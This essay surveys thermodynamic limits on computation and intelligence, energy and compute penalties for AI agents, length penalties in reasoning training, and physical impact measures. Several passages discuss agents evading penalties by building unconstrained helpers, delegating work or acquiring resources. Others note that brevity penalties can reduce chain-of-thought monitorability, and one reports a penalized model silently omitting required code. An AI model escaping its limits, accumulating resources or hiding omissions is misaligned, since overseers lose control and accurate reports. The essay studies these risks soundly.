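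Another reply in the comments accepts both assumptions but rejects the conclusion, because the assumptions imply only that exponential growth eventually breaks down, which could happen after machines far surpass people. If self-improvement stopped after ten doublings past human level, most people would still call the result a singularity.

The commenter who questioned hippke's estimate also argued that the brain of an exceptionally intelligent 20-year-old has used about 3 megawatt-hours since birth, so no physical law can require more than that to produce such a mind. Someone answered that this leaves out evolution, which spent millions of years producing the 700 megabytes of information in human DNA. The commenter replied that writing 700 megabytes into memory takes about 6 picojoules at the Landauer scale. Evolution used its energy to find the design, and engineers don't physically have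 to search the same way. I think the commenter is right about the physical limit, though the exchange doesn't settle how much energy a practical search would take.

The assumption of diminishing returns is plausible, and the commenters mostly accepted it for test scores. But what a system can accomplish may not follow the same curve. One commenter noted that gorillas have 56% as many cortical neurons as humans, yet humans accomplish far more than twice as much.

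### How close the brain is to the limits

The brain matters to this argument because it is the only working example of general intelligence that runs on roughly 20 watts. If it is close to the physical limit of efficiency, machines that match it will have little room to become more efficient. If it is a million times less efficient than that limit, hardware could still improve a millionfold after machines match people, perhaps very quickly if AI does the engineering.

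Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits for its size. DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that it is far from them. They disagree about reliability, synapses and wires.

A stored bit needs an energy barrier to protect it from thermal noise. Cannell puts the energy for a reliable bit at about one electronvolt (eV), or $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, which is 56 times $kT \ln 2$ at room temperature. He assumes the computer loses all of this energy when it erases the bit. DaemonicSigil answers that a machine can recover most of it, so the unavoidable loss is still only $kT \ln 2$. Cannell responds that $kT \ln 2$ applies only to erasure that is infinitely slow or fails half the time.

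He is right about speed but wrong about failure. An erasure that fails half the time has erased nothing, and its minimum heat is zero. In the 2012 bead experiment, the barrier was more than $8\,kT$ high, yet slow erasures gave off well under $1\,kT$ on average. Ordinary chips, however, lose the whole energy of each bit, and the heat also depends on how a device is driven. In *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues studied erasure under control signals that look the same forwards and backwards in time. With such signals, the heat far exceeds Landauer's bound and grows without limit as errors become rarer. Avoiding this requires signals that are not symmetric in time.

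Cannell treats a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a device that multiplies a signal by a stored strength, with up to about 8 bits of precision. An analog device gets that precision by averaging over many charge carriers, around 100,000 by his estimate, which takes thousands of electronvolts. DaemonicSigil points out that the multiplication could instead be digital, in which case it discards at most the 16 bits of its two inputs, for a minimum of 0.32 eV.

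That minimum assumes a circuit that erases no intermediate results. Scaling the transistor counts that Ho and colleagues give for 4-bit arithmetic suggests that a conventional 8-bit multiplier switches between 120 and 12,000 transistors. At 1 eV each, the total is 120 to 12,000 eV, which includes the 6,000 eV that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell. Cannell's figure is therefore reasonable for ordinary circuits, but nearly 20,000 times too high as a thermodynamic limit.

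Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each a nanometre long, that pass a bit along and lose up to 1 eV at every step. That comes to between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use. The model estimates that the brain's wiring uses up to about one watt. DaemonicSigil answers that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive coasting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

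Steven Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), explains why real chips match Cannell's number even though, in his view, the model behind it is wrong. The voltage on a short wire rises everywhere at once, so the bit isn't copied from tile to tile as the model assumes. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry information down the wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because the energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, their wires lose roughly half a million times more energy than they need to. Byrnes lists possible remedies, such as tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches, but doesn't expect any of them soon.

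The dispute led to a small prize contest. One winning entry, reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), calculated the heat lost in a 100-metre coaxial cable. When one watt is sent in, 0.906 watts turn to heat, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The example shows that the limit is not a law of physics, but it doesn't show how to build a better chip, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to fit on one. The organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, came to think the tile model "likely invalid".

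Cannell conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and that "fundamental" was a regrettable word for his limit on wires. His remaining claim is about engineering and may well be roughly right, but it is much weaker than a claim about thermodynamic limits because a single practical invention could overturn it.

Even if Cannell were right about everything, his figures would not cap what an AI can do. The brain's power budget reflects the food our ancestors could find, which doesn't limit a data centre. He estimates that a brain-like computer running a thousand times faster than a brain would draw about 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster about 10 megawatts. He doubts that anyone could cool the faster machine if it were the size of a brain. A larger one would be easier to cool, but its signals would have further to travel. In a comment on *$250 prize for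 checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he calculated that 5 terawatts, more than the world was then producing, could run 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each. He thought chips would run short long before energy did.

### What a 20-watt brain says about FLOP

Landauer's principle can also set an upper bound on how much computation a machine needs to match a brain. If the brain runs on 20 watts and erasing a bit takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, the brain can erase at most about $10^{22}$ bits a second. If a FLOP does at least as much as one erasure, $10^{22}$ FLOP/s should be enough to match the brain.

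The physicist David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the first step is legitimate as a rough upper bound. Anyone who thinks the brain needs much more than $10^{22}$ FLOP/s would have to answer it. A rigorous version would require a large research project. Landauer's principle concerns the fall in entropy during each step of a calculation, whereas a brain constantly takes in new information while its total entropy hardly changes. The simple formula also ignores the brain's several heat baths and the long-range correlations between its bits.

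Wolpert expects the true number of erasures to be far lower. A neuron uses elaborate machinery to send one bit along its length. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, come within about a factor of 100 of Landauer's bound, but he expects neurons to do much worse. Jess Riedel, another physicist, is similarly doubtful in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). Riedel points out that nerves carrying simple commands to muscles use far more energy than the information requires, partly because such a complicated system needs redundancy.

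The step from erasures to FLOP is less certain. Wolpert warns that simulating a brain could take much more computation than reproducing what it does, because some of its operations come directly from its chemistry and are hard to imitate in silicon. The bound is still informative about reproducing the brain's abilities. On current chips, $10^{22}$ FLOP/s would draw about 35 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan's method gives $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ watts for matching one brain, some 9,000 times more. At the low end, commenters in the brain-efficiency debate estimate that the brain performs around $10^{15}$ synaptic operations a second. If one FLOP could replace each operation, current chips would need only 3.5 kilowatts. A regulator cannot determine how much power a dangerous system would need from an estimate that ranges from 3.5 kilowatts to 35 gigawatts.

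Energy use is also a poor guide to what a brain is doing. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that demanding mental tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest. For a 20-watt brain that is one extra watt, so power readings would barely differ between a person working on a proof and one watching television.

### Intelligence per watt

Perrier tries to turn the whole argument into mathematics. He gives an agent a score $I$, a weighted sum of its results on a set of tasks, each between 0 and 1. The agent performs $N$ irreversible operations over a time $\tau$, and its hardware uses $F$ times the Landauer minimum for each, so its energy use is $E = F N kT \ln 2$. He then assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, or $I \le \alpha N$. The constant $\alpha$ is the most intelligence that one operation can yield.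 Dividing power by intelligence gives his measure, watts per intelligence:

$$\Phi = \frac{P}{I} = \frac{E}{\tau I} \ge \frac{F\,kT \ln 2}{\alpha \tau}$$

The algebra is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumption. Nobody has measured $\alpha$, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many watts any level of intelligence requires. Perrier also does not show that $\alpha$ has a maximum. Better algorithms raise it, and a reversible machine might need to erase little more than its old input, in which case $\alpha$ could be enormous. He acknowledges that the link between irreversibility and intelligence is an assumption and that it's unclear how far it generalizes.

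Perrier's second theorem is meant to go further by limiting intelligence per watt according to how probable and how complex a change in the agent's state is. The printed proof doesn't seem to establish this. In the proof, intelligence is at most $\alpha$ times the irreversible change in complexity, and power is at least $kT \ln 2 / \tau$ times the same change. Dividing the first bound by the second cancels the change in complexity and leaves $\alpha\tau / (kT \ln 2)$, which is the first theorem again with $F = 1$. The third theorem, about agents that reorganize themselves, uses similar reasoning and has the same gap.

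The sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), compares reusable structure in a computer to a chemical catalyst. Such structure allows a whole family of calculations to be done with fewer resources, and it can be reused afterward. This seems a good description of a trained model or a well-chosen algorithm, and suggests why a fixed conversion rate between operations and intelligence is hard to defend.

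### Bits per joule

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes one measure for learning and another for control, instead of a single score for intelligence. Both measures use mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

The learning measure concerns hidden facts about the environment, $Z$, and the agent's internal state, $W$. Suppose a maze has eight equally likely layouts and a robot works out which one it is in. It has learned three bits. The measure divides what the agent has newly learned by the energy it consumed:

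$$\eta_{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{I(W^{\text{post}}; Z \mid W^{\text{pre}})}{E_{\text{cons}}}$$

The control measure uses "empowerment", the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what its sensors later detect. A robot arm that can reliably put a block in any of eight places has three bits of empowerment. Dividing empowerment by expected energy use gives bits per joule. The result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If waiting is counted as using no energy and the world changes by itself, an agent may seem to exert control without using energy, so Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to report idle energy separately.

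Neither measure reflects how much a bit matters. Choosing whether to open a dam counts as one bit, and choosing among eight places for a block counts as three. Takahashi and Hayashi say that the learning measure concerns information, not reward or usefulness, and they don't offer the two measures as a general score for intelligence.

A ceiling on learning follows in three steps. An existing thermodynamic theorem limits what a learner can gain from its data to $(\Delta S + Q/T)/(k \ln 2)$ bits, where $\Delta S$ is the change in the learner's entropy and $Q$ is the heat it gives off. The learner can't find out more about the environment than its data contain. If it keeps reusing the same memory, its entropy doesn't change on average, so $\Delta S = 0$. The information gained is then at most $Q/(kT \ln 2)$, which is $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits per joule of heat at room temperature.

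Real training falls far below this ceiling. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can hold at most $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. If training it took 97 GWh, it retained less than 0.05 bits per joule, about $10^{22}$ times below the ceiling. Diminishing returns set in for other reasons. Under the usual scaling laws, a model's error in predicting text falls as a small power $\alpha$ of training compute $C$ (a different $\alpha$ from Perrier's), so the gain from each further joule shrinks in proportion to $C^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute these diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering losses, not thermodynamics.

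### Learning without giving off heat

The ceiling also depends on the accounting boundary, and Takahashi and Hayashi prove this with a simple construction. Let $Z$ be a string of $n$ bits that describes the environment. A memory register $M$, also $n$ bits long, enters the boundary already set to all zeros, and the budget doesn't charge for preparing it. The agent then applies an XOR to each pair of bits, which flips the bit in $M$ if the matching bit in $Z$ is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone:

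$$(z, m) \mapsto (z, m \oplus z)$$

If $Z$ is 1011, the register goes from 0000 to 1011. It now holds a copy of $Z$, so the agent has gained all the information in $Z$, which is $n$ bits if every string is equally likely. The step is reversible, because a second XOR turns the register back to 0000. Since the step erases no information, Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat, and a slow enough machine could give off arbitrarily little. The information gained per joule of heat inside the boundary therefore has no upper limit.

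The calculation leaves out the energy needed to prepare the blank register. Setting used memory to zero erases whatever it held, and that erasure happened outside the boundary. An agent with a fixed amount of memory soon runs out of blank registers. It can undo the copy without dissipating energy, but then it loses what it learned. If it overwrites the copy, it must release at least the heat required by Landauer's principle. The cap therefore applies again once the boundary includes the preparation of memory. Takahashi and Hayashi also want researchers to report speed alongside bits per joule, because the heat approaches zero only as the time needed approaches infinity.

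The Landauer minimum energy for blanking a terabyte of memory is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ joules, which is negligible in practice. Other inputs from outside the agent's computer take far more energy to prepare. If an agent receives a trained model whose training run used 97 GWh, a meter that covers only the agent's own computer would record only the energy used to copy the file.

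## Charging an agent for the energy or compute it uses

The accounting boundary also affects which plans an agent chooses when its goal includes a limit on energy or compute. Let $U$ measure how well the agent does its task and $E$ the energy or compute it uses. Besides charging a price $\lambda$ for each unit of $E$, the designer can allow a maximum of $B$:

$$\text{maximize } U - \lambda E \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{maximize } U \text{ subject to } E \le B$$

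### A price or an allowance

Suppose $U$ is the probability that the task succeeds. With a penalty of $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per joule, a plan that uses an extra 10 kJ is worth choosing only if it raises that probability by more than one percentage point. A penalty that is too low has no effect, and one that is too high makes doing nothing the best choice.

An allowance has similar extremes, since a huge $B$ limits nothing and a $B$ of zero rules out every action. Between these extremes, an agent with an allowance gains nothing by leaving some of it unused. It will therefore spend the last kilojoule raising its chance of success from 99.90% to 99.91%, whereas an agent charged for each joule stops well before that.

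Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per joule from an agent's utility $U$ does not necessarily limit the total energy it uses. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and each paperclip adds more to $U$ than the penalty for the energy it takes, the agent should never stop making them. The total is limited only if $U$ has a maximum. When $U$ can't exceed 1, a plan that uses more than $1/\lambda$ joules scores worse than doing nothing, so at $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ the agent never plans to use more than 1 MJ.

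An older idea from online forums combines a goal that levels off with a penalty that rises more steeply as the agent uses more resources. In its example, a street-lighting controller gains nothing from extra brightness once the light is within an acceptable band, but the extra resources still add to its penalty. If the penalty grows with the square of the energy used, an extra joule adds 100 times as much at 1 MJ as at 10 kJ. The controller might still consider remote threats to its lamps, such as asteroids, but the penalty gives it a reason to stop because considering them also uses resources.

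### Lazy and mild agents

The forum post *Laziness in AI* says that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power, but that most people dislike hard work too much to try to take over the world. It therefore proposes penalizing an AI heavily for hard work, especially immediate work. Half of the AI's utility would depend on keeping its work below a threshold for the next hour, half of the remainder on the hour after that, and so on.

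A commenter suggested predicting the joules needed to reach each candidate goal and rejecting those that would take a lot of energy. An AI that values smiles could speak friendly words to everybody or wire people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. The wiring would take far more energy, so an AI that conserves energy might prefer the friendly words. The comparison depends on the period the calculation covers, because the AI would have to keep repeating the friendly words but would only need to do the wiring once. The commenter also suggested minimizing the computation used for planning, arguing that people can understand and react to simple plans more easily.

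*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* develops the idea of penalizing an agent for planning. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so its thinking is a physical process that its goal can refer to. If the goal penalizes thinking, the agent should stop looking for better plans once it has a fairly good one, a behaviour the post calls mild optimization. The post uses compute as an example of how to measure thinking, but describes it as a crude measure.

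The post illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets printed with random numbers between 0 and 1. Each ticket costs $c$, and the player can cash in only the highest. If the best number so far is $x$, the next ticket beats it with probability $1-x$, by $(1-x)/2$ on average. The player should therefore stop when

$$\frac{(1-x)^2}{2} < c \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad x > 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

If each ticket costs 0.02, the player should stop at the first one worth more than 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. If a ticket costs 0.5 or more, even one isn't worth buying. An agent that loses some utility each time it evaluates a plan faces the same choice, and it maximizes its expected utility by settling for a good-enough plan. The post suggests that the agent may therefore have no reason to rewrite itself into a more aggressive optimizer.

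The mildness disappears as planning takes less compute. If a better algorithm evaluates each plan with a hundredth of the compute, $c$ falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 and the agent keeps searching until it finds a plan worth at least 0.98. A capable planner may also find an excellent plan on its first attempt instead of drawing plans at random. According to the post, a designer would also struggle in practice to charge for deliberation without charging for the compute that carries out the plan. The agent would then favour plans that take little compute to execute, whether or not they are mild.

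### Three plans for one task

Suppose an agent can do a task directly for 10 kJ, build elaborate safeguards against failure for 1 MJ, or send a 5 J message that gets other people's machines to do the task for 12 kJ. The table gives each plan an invented chance of success and scores it at $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per joule.

| Plan | Chance of success | Agent's own energy | Everyone's energy | Score, own energy counted | Score, all energy counted |
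|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it directly | 0.990 | 10 kJ | 10 kJ | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Build safeguards | 0.999 | 1 MJ | 1 MJ | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Send a message | 0.985 | 5 J | 12 kJ | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the agent builds the safeguards because they give the highest chance of success. The penalty stops this, as intended. But the agent then sends the message if the penalty counts only its own energy, and does the task directly if the penalty counts everyone's.

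Raising $\lambda$ makes delegation more attractive. If only the agent's own energy counts, it works directly when $\lambda$ is between about $9 \times 10^{-9}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per joule, sends the message when $\lambda$ is higher, and does nothing once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.2 per joule. If a slightly different 5 J message could get others to build the safeguards, the agent would send that one at any $\lambda$ below 0.2, and the penalty would save no energy.

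If the charge covers everyone's energy use, an agent would be charged 0.36 at this price for each hour a person spends on the task, because the person's body uses roughly 360 kJ in that time. The person would have used nearly all of that energy anyway. Charging only for the extra energy seems fairer, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the agent, a difficulty that also affects measures of an agent's impact on the world.

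### Helpers outside the boundary

An agent can also build its own helpers. A commenter on *Exploring Mild Behaviour* asked why an agent that wants to think efficiently wouldn't make a copy of itself without that constraint, since the constraint applies only to its own thinking.

One reply in forum discussions is to run the agent inside a closed computer and charge it for everything that happens there, including the work of any helpers. This could work for a system that only answers mathematical questions. It doesn't help with an agent that sends messages, because others can act on those messages outside the computer.

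*Exploring Mild Behaviour* replies that before the agent has delegated anything, it is still penalised for its own thinking, so it tends to take the first acceptable action it finds. If most acceptable actions don't involve escaping the penalty, it may never escape. The post acknowledges that the risk of escape accumulates. At a 0.1% chance of escape per step, the agent has a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 steps, and afterwards nothing makes it mild. A partial escape reduces the penalty on thinking and makes further escape more likely, so behaviour could change abruptly. This reply also depends on the agent being unlikely to think of delegation early, which seems doubtful, since asking someone else is one of the most obvious ways to get a job done.

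Designers can instead charge an agent for the tools and other models it calls, and several working systems do. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to call tools and larger models. The small model's reward falls as the whole task takes more money and time, with calls to other models counted at their market prices. On two benchmarks the system beat OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 30% of the cost. *History Matters* (2026) adds up the costs of every model that attempts a question and charges an extra 5% for each handoff.

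These schemes work because every helper has a known price. The choice of what to charge for can change which helper gets the work. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) assigns tasks to models of four sizes according to the expected cost and value of their plans. Adding a charge for the delay caused by using tools cut the largest model's share of the work from 23% to 11%, with the same models and tasks.

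Some developers leave most helper work out of the count deliberately. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training a model to split tasks among parallel helpers. The limit applies to "critical steps", which count the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest helper in each group:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

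If the main agent takes one step to start ten helpers, each helper takes 12 steps, and the main agent takes one more to combine their results, the total is 122 steps but only 14 are critical. Counting critical steps is a sensible way to measure waiting time, and the method made some searches up to 4.5 times faster. It would not work as a limit on compute, because a thousand helpers would count the same as ten. The developers also rewarded the model for starting helpers. To guard against "spurious parallelism", in which the model started many helpers without dividing the work sensibly, they added a reward for subtasks that helpers finished.

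Delegating work can increase an agent's total cost. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other agents, two agents cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much when they had to delegate at least five subtasks as when they worked alone. *Delegent* (2026) tries to make delegation cheaper by having an expensive model pass tool-heavy work to small models on a local machine. If the objective charged only for the expensive model's steps, an agent would have the same incentive to delegate whether delegation raised or lowered the total cost.

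### Errors in the meter

Engineers can estimate the energy use of known hardware fairly accurately. *TokenJoule* (2026), a method for calculating a language model's energy use from its design, came within 7% of measured energy on the researchers' own chips and within 9.5% on outside measurements. A 7% error on 10 kJ would change the score by only 0.0007, which would hardly affect the three plans.

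Gaps in a meter are more serious, because an agent can lower its charge by shifting work to whatever the meter misses. *TokenJoule* notes that some memory traffic and wasted arithmetic draw energy without making a program run longer, so an agent charged for running time has no reason to avoid them. Closed models leave a larger gap. Because researchers could not run GPT-4 on their own hardware, *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) estimates its compute at 444 billion FLOP per token from leaked information about the model's size. The paper then assumes ideal chip performance to get a lower bound on energy.

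A designer can also discard information when converting a reading into a penalty. *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026) trains a model to choose which other model should answer a query, and ranks the candidates by energy use, from least to most. Candidates that use 10, 11 and 1,000 joules receive penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the penalties would be the same if the second candidate used 900. Ranking keeps the penalty on the same scale as the reward for correct answers, but the agent no longer learns which savings are large.

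An energy charge also has to account for failed attempts. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) divides the energy of all attempts by the number of verified successes, so an agent that uses 100 joules per attempt and succeeds half the time uses 200 joules per completed task. Energy per token does not reflect the success rate. Even the paper's broadest measure, which includes the agent's tools, leaves out the energy used to load the model and check the result.

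### Investments that pay for themselves

An agent that minimizes total energy may have good reason to use a lot early on to save more later. Suppose it expects to do a million tasks at 10 kJ each, or 10 GJ in total. If it spends 1 GJ on equipment that halves the energy per task, the total falls to 6 GJ. The penalty therefore rewards the agent for acquiring resources and building things, which it was supposed to discourage. In a forum version of this objection, the lighting controller makes money on the stock market and buys a generator so that its own thinking becomes free. The defender replied that the money also counts as a resource, but conceded that it is hard to define "resources directed towards this goal" for a machine.

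A short horizon removes many of these incentives. In the example, the equipment saves 5 kJ per task, so it takes 200,000 tasks to recover the energy used to build it, and an agent whose goal covers 100 tasks should not build it. An hourly energy cap would also prevent the agent from suddenly using a large amount of energy to save more later.

The hourly scheme in *Laziness in AI* has a similar effect. If the agent exceeds the threshold in the next hour, it loses half of the remaining utility that depends on laziness, and all later hours together account for only the other half. The agent therefore can't gain by working hard now to save itself work later. It can still build up resources slowly by staying below the threshold.

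### The agent that does nothing

*Exploring Mild Behaviour* describes a possible advantage of a compute charge high enough to stop an agent working. In its example, an agent solves puzzles that get steadily harder. Once the charge for further checking or another puzzle outweighs the benefit, the agent does best by using as little compute as possible, which might include switching itself off. That would be useful in a system that people worry about shutting down, but the same agent might give up at once if the puzzles looked too hard.

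The obvious remedy is to set a minimum standard of performance. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) does this for language models by seeking the shortest reasoning that keeps performance above a chosen level. For a powerful agent, a minimum could bring back the original problem. If the designer of the three-plan agent required a 99.9% chance of success, only the elaborate safeguards would qualify, however much energy they used.

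### Training models to think less

Developers already penalize language models for long reasoning because it is slow and expensive. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Generating one token takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter, so for a given model the number of tokens is a reasonable measure of inference compute.

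*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested the simplest penalty on a model with a billion parameters. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each token subtracted 0.005. After 50 training steps, the average answer to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average score still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, so the problem was the size of the penalty, not a failure of the training. A token had to add half a percentage point of accuracy to offset its penalty, and the lost tokens had added less than 0.4 each on average.

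Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set an allowance instead and let the training find the price. They chose an average length $B$, raised $\lambda$ whenever answers exceeded it, and lowered $\lambda$ otherwise. When they charged for every token, the model's answers collapsed to almost nothing early in training. They therefore charged only for the excess over $B$:

$$\text{score} = r - \lambda \max\left\{\frac{L - B}{B},\, 0\right\}$$

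Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the answer's length. They also capped $\lambda$ at $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer allowed. Without the cap, a long correct answer could score below a short wrong one. With $B = 2{,}000$ and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the cap is 1. At that value, a correct answer of maximum length scores zero, the same as a short wrong one.

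The table shows their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training budget (tokens) | Average length in tests | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5,176 | 51.06% |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.28% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 49.11% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 48.33% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 47.05% |

A budget of 2,000 tokens cut length by 52% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Only part of this reduction in length came from the penalty, since ordinary reinforcement learning also shortened answers by 33%, probably because training cut them off at about 4,000 tokens. The budget influenced how many tokens the model used but did not cap its use after training. In every row, the model exceeded its budget during testing, when the problems were often harder and answers could run to 32,000 tokens. On a difficult mathematics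 competition, the model with a budget of 2,000 used 3,976 tokens on average.

Penalties work better still when they distinguish useful reasoning steps from useless ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step contributes to the correct answer and mainly penalizes those that contribute little. Reasoning became 56.3% shorter while accuracy rose by 4.3%. Much of what these models write is apparently unnecessary, and some of it may reduce accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* likewise found that accuracy in mathematics and coding peaks at an intermediate length.

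A strong enough penalty on length removes reasoning the model needs. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tested three penalty strengths and found that stronger penalties lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Early in training, shorter answers were more often correct, but this relationship weakened as training with the penalty continued, as would be expected if the model first cut repetition and then began cutting reasoning it needed.

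The details of the reward formula also caused unwanted behaviour. If the reward favours an exact length, a model can pad its output with repetition, according to the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that rewarding brevity in wrong answers as well as right ones lowered accuracy and made answers longer overall, because short wrong answers competed with long correct ones. *Shorten After You're Right*, by Yuan, Xie and colleagues, also applies its penalty only to correct attempts. But in the version of this rule used in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, failures earn the same reward however much energy they use, so an agent has no incentive to save energy on tasks it is likely to fail.

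Leaving out a length penalty can also cause problems. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without one padded its final answers, apparently because longer answers scored higher, while its reasoning barely grew. Adding the penalty stopped the padding.

Companies also train large commercial models with such penalties. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company trained the model to be correct "subject to a penalty on thinking time". On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again to improve further. Meta also runs several agents in parallel on hard problems, which improves results but multiplies the compute. A penalty on time does not discourage this, because it adds little delay.

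### Whether shorter reasoning makes a model safer

*side effects of length penalty in rl*, a 2026 forum post, examined whether a length penalty changes anything besides length and accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a length penalty on correct answers only, then asked it to count the spelling errors in a long text that contained one. The original model usually checked every word and was right 94% of the time. The penalized model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had skimmed the text paragraph by paragraph. With 100 trials for each model, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. In a programming task, a more heavily penalized model often left out code it should have copied unchanged, without mentioning the omission in its reasoning.

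The researchers also tested whether the model's reasoning was faithful, meaning that it revealed what had influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Penalized models more often revealed that they had relied on the hint, and shorter answers alone did not explain the increase. An earlier study had found the opposite, but it searched for words from the hint, whereas the new study used another AI model to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. The result is encouraging but may not extend to larger models or stronger penalties. The researchers found no severe side effects, although the penalized models refused requests for help with fraud or deception more curtly.

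A penalty meant to restrain an agent could make it harder to supervise. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) found that a reward for brevity suppressed 4,023 tokens and promoted 141. The suppressed tokens often begin explanations, checks or multi-step derivations. OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons that chains of thought may become less useful to people monitoring a model.

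A penalty on visible reasoning may not reduce the planning it is meant to limit. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) charged agents up to 0.005 points for each token of written planning. The agents wrote plans less often and kept them shorter, which reduced inference compute, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the agents had absorbed the planning into their trained behaviour, where it no longer needed separate tokens. The penalty did not cover the compute used to train that skill.

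The safety proposals in *Laziness in AI* and *Exploring Mild Behaviour* also differ from these experiments because they describe an agent that weighs its use of energy or compute whenever it makes a plan. In the experiments, the penalty is part of the training score, and the finished model may have learned only a habit of writing less about mathematics. A commenter on *Laziness in AI* raised this as the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may not pursue the goal its designers rewarded. None of the length-penalty experiments gave a model the chance to seize resources, disable its meter or recruit people to do its work, so they don't show whether a larger penalty would make a model less likely to try.

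## Measuring an agent's impact by physical change

An impact measure is a formula for how much an agent changes the world. The designer subtracts the result from the agent's reward. This is meant to account for the agent's effects on the rest of the world, which a penalty on its own energy or compute use doesn't cover. A designer who can't list every possible harm can still tell the agent to change as little as possible. Physical quantities are a natural starting point, since any harm has to move or alter something.

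### Adding up the movement of atoms

Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a very simple measure. The designer picks a "null action" that amounts to doing nothing. For each plan $\pi$, the agent predicts how far every atom would end up from where it would have been under the null action $\pi_0$, and adds up the distances:

$$\text{penalty}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \left|x_i(\pi) - x_i(\pi_0)\right|\right]$$

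Here $x_i$ is the position of atom $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the agent's uncertainty. An agent told to paint cars pink would receive a small penalty for moving some paint and an enormous one if it used self-replicating machines that kept spreading afterwards. Yudkowsky raises the measure mainly to show how it fails.

One problem is that the sum gives every atom the same weight. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes an AI that realizes its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would add very little to the sum by comparison. A rough calculation supports this. All living human bodies contain about $5 \times 10^{37}$ atoms and the Earth contains about $1.3 \times 10^{50}$, so moving the Earth a thousandth of a millimetre adds more than twice as much to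 the sum as moving every human body 1,000 kilometres.

### Chaotic effects

Weather amplifies tiny disturbances. If the agent moves an arm, air molecules all over the world will eventually be somewhere else. A penalty on physical change is then huge and roughly equal for every action, so it doesn't influence which one the agent picks. Yudkowsky points out that the agent might as well cause a hurricane on purpose, because the air was going to move anyway. Only doing nothing avoids the penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that the agent will therefore do nothing unless the penalty is weak, and that a weak penalty may not prevent real harm.

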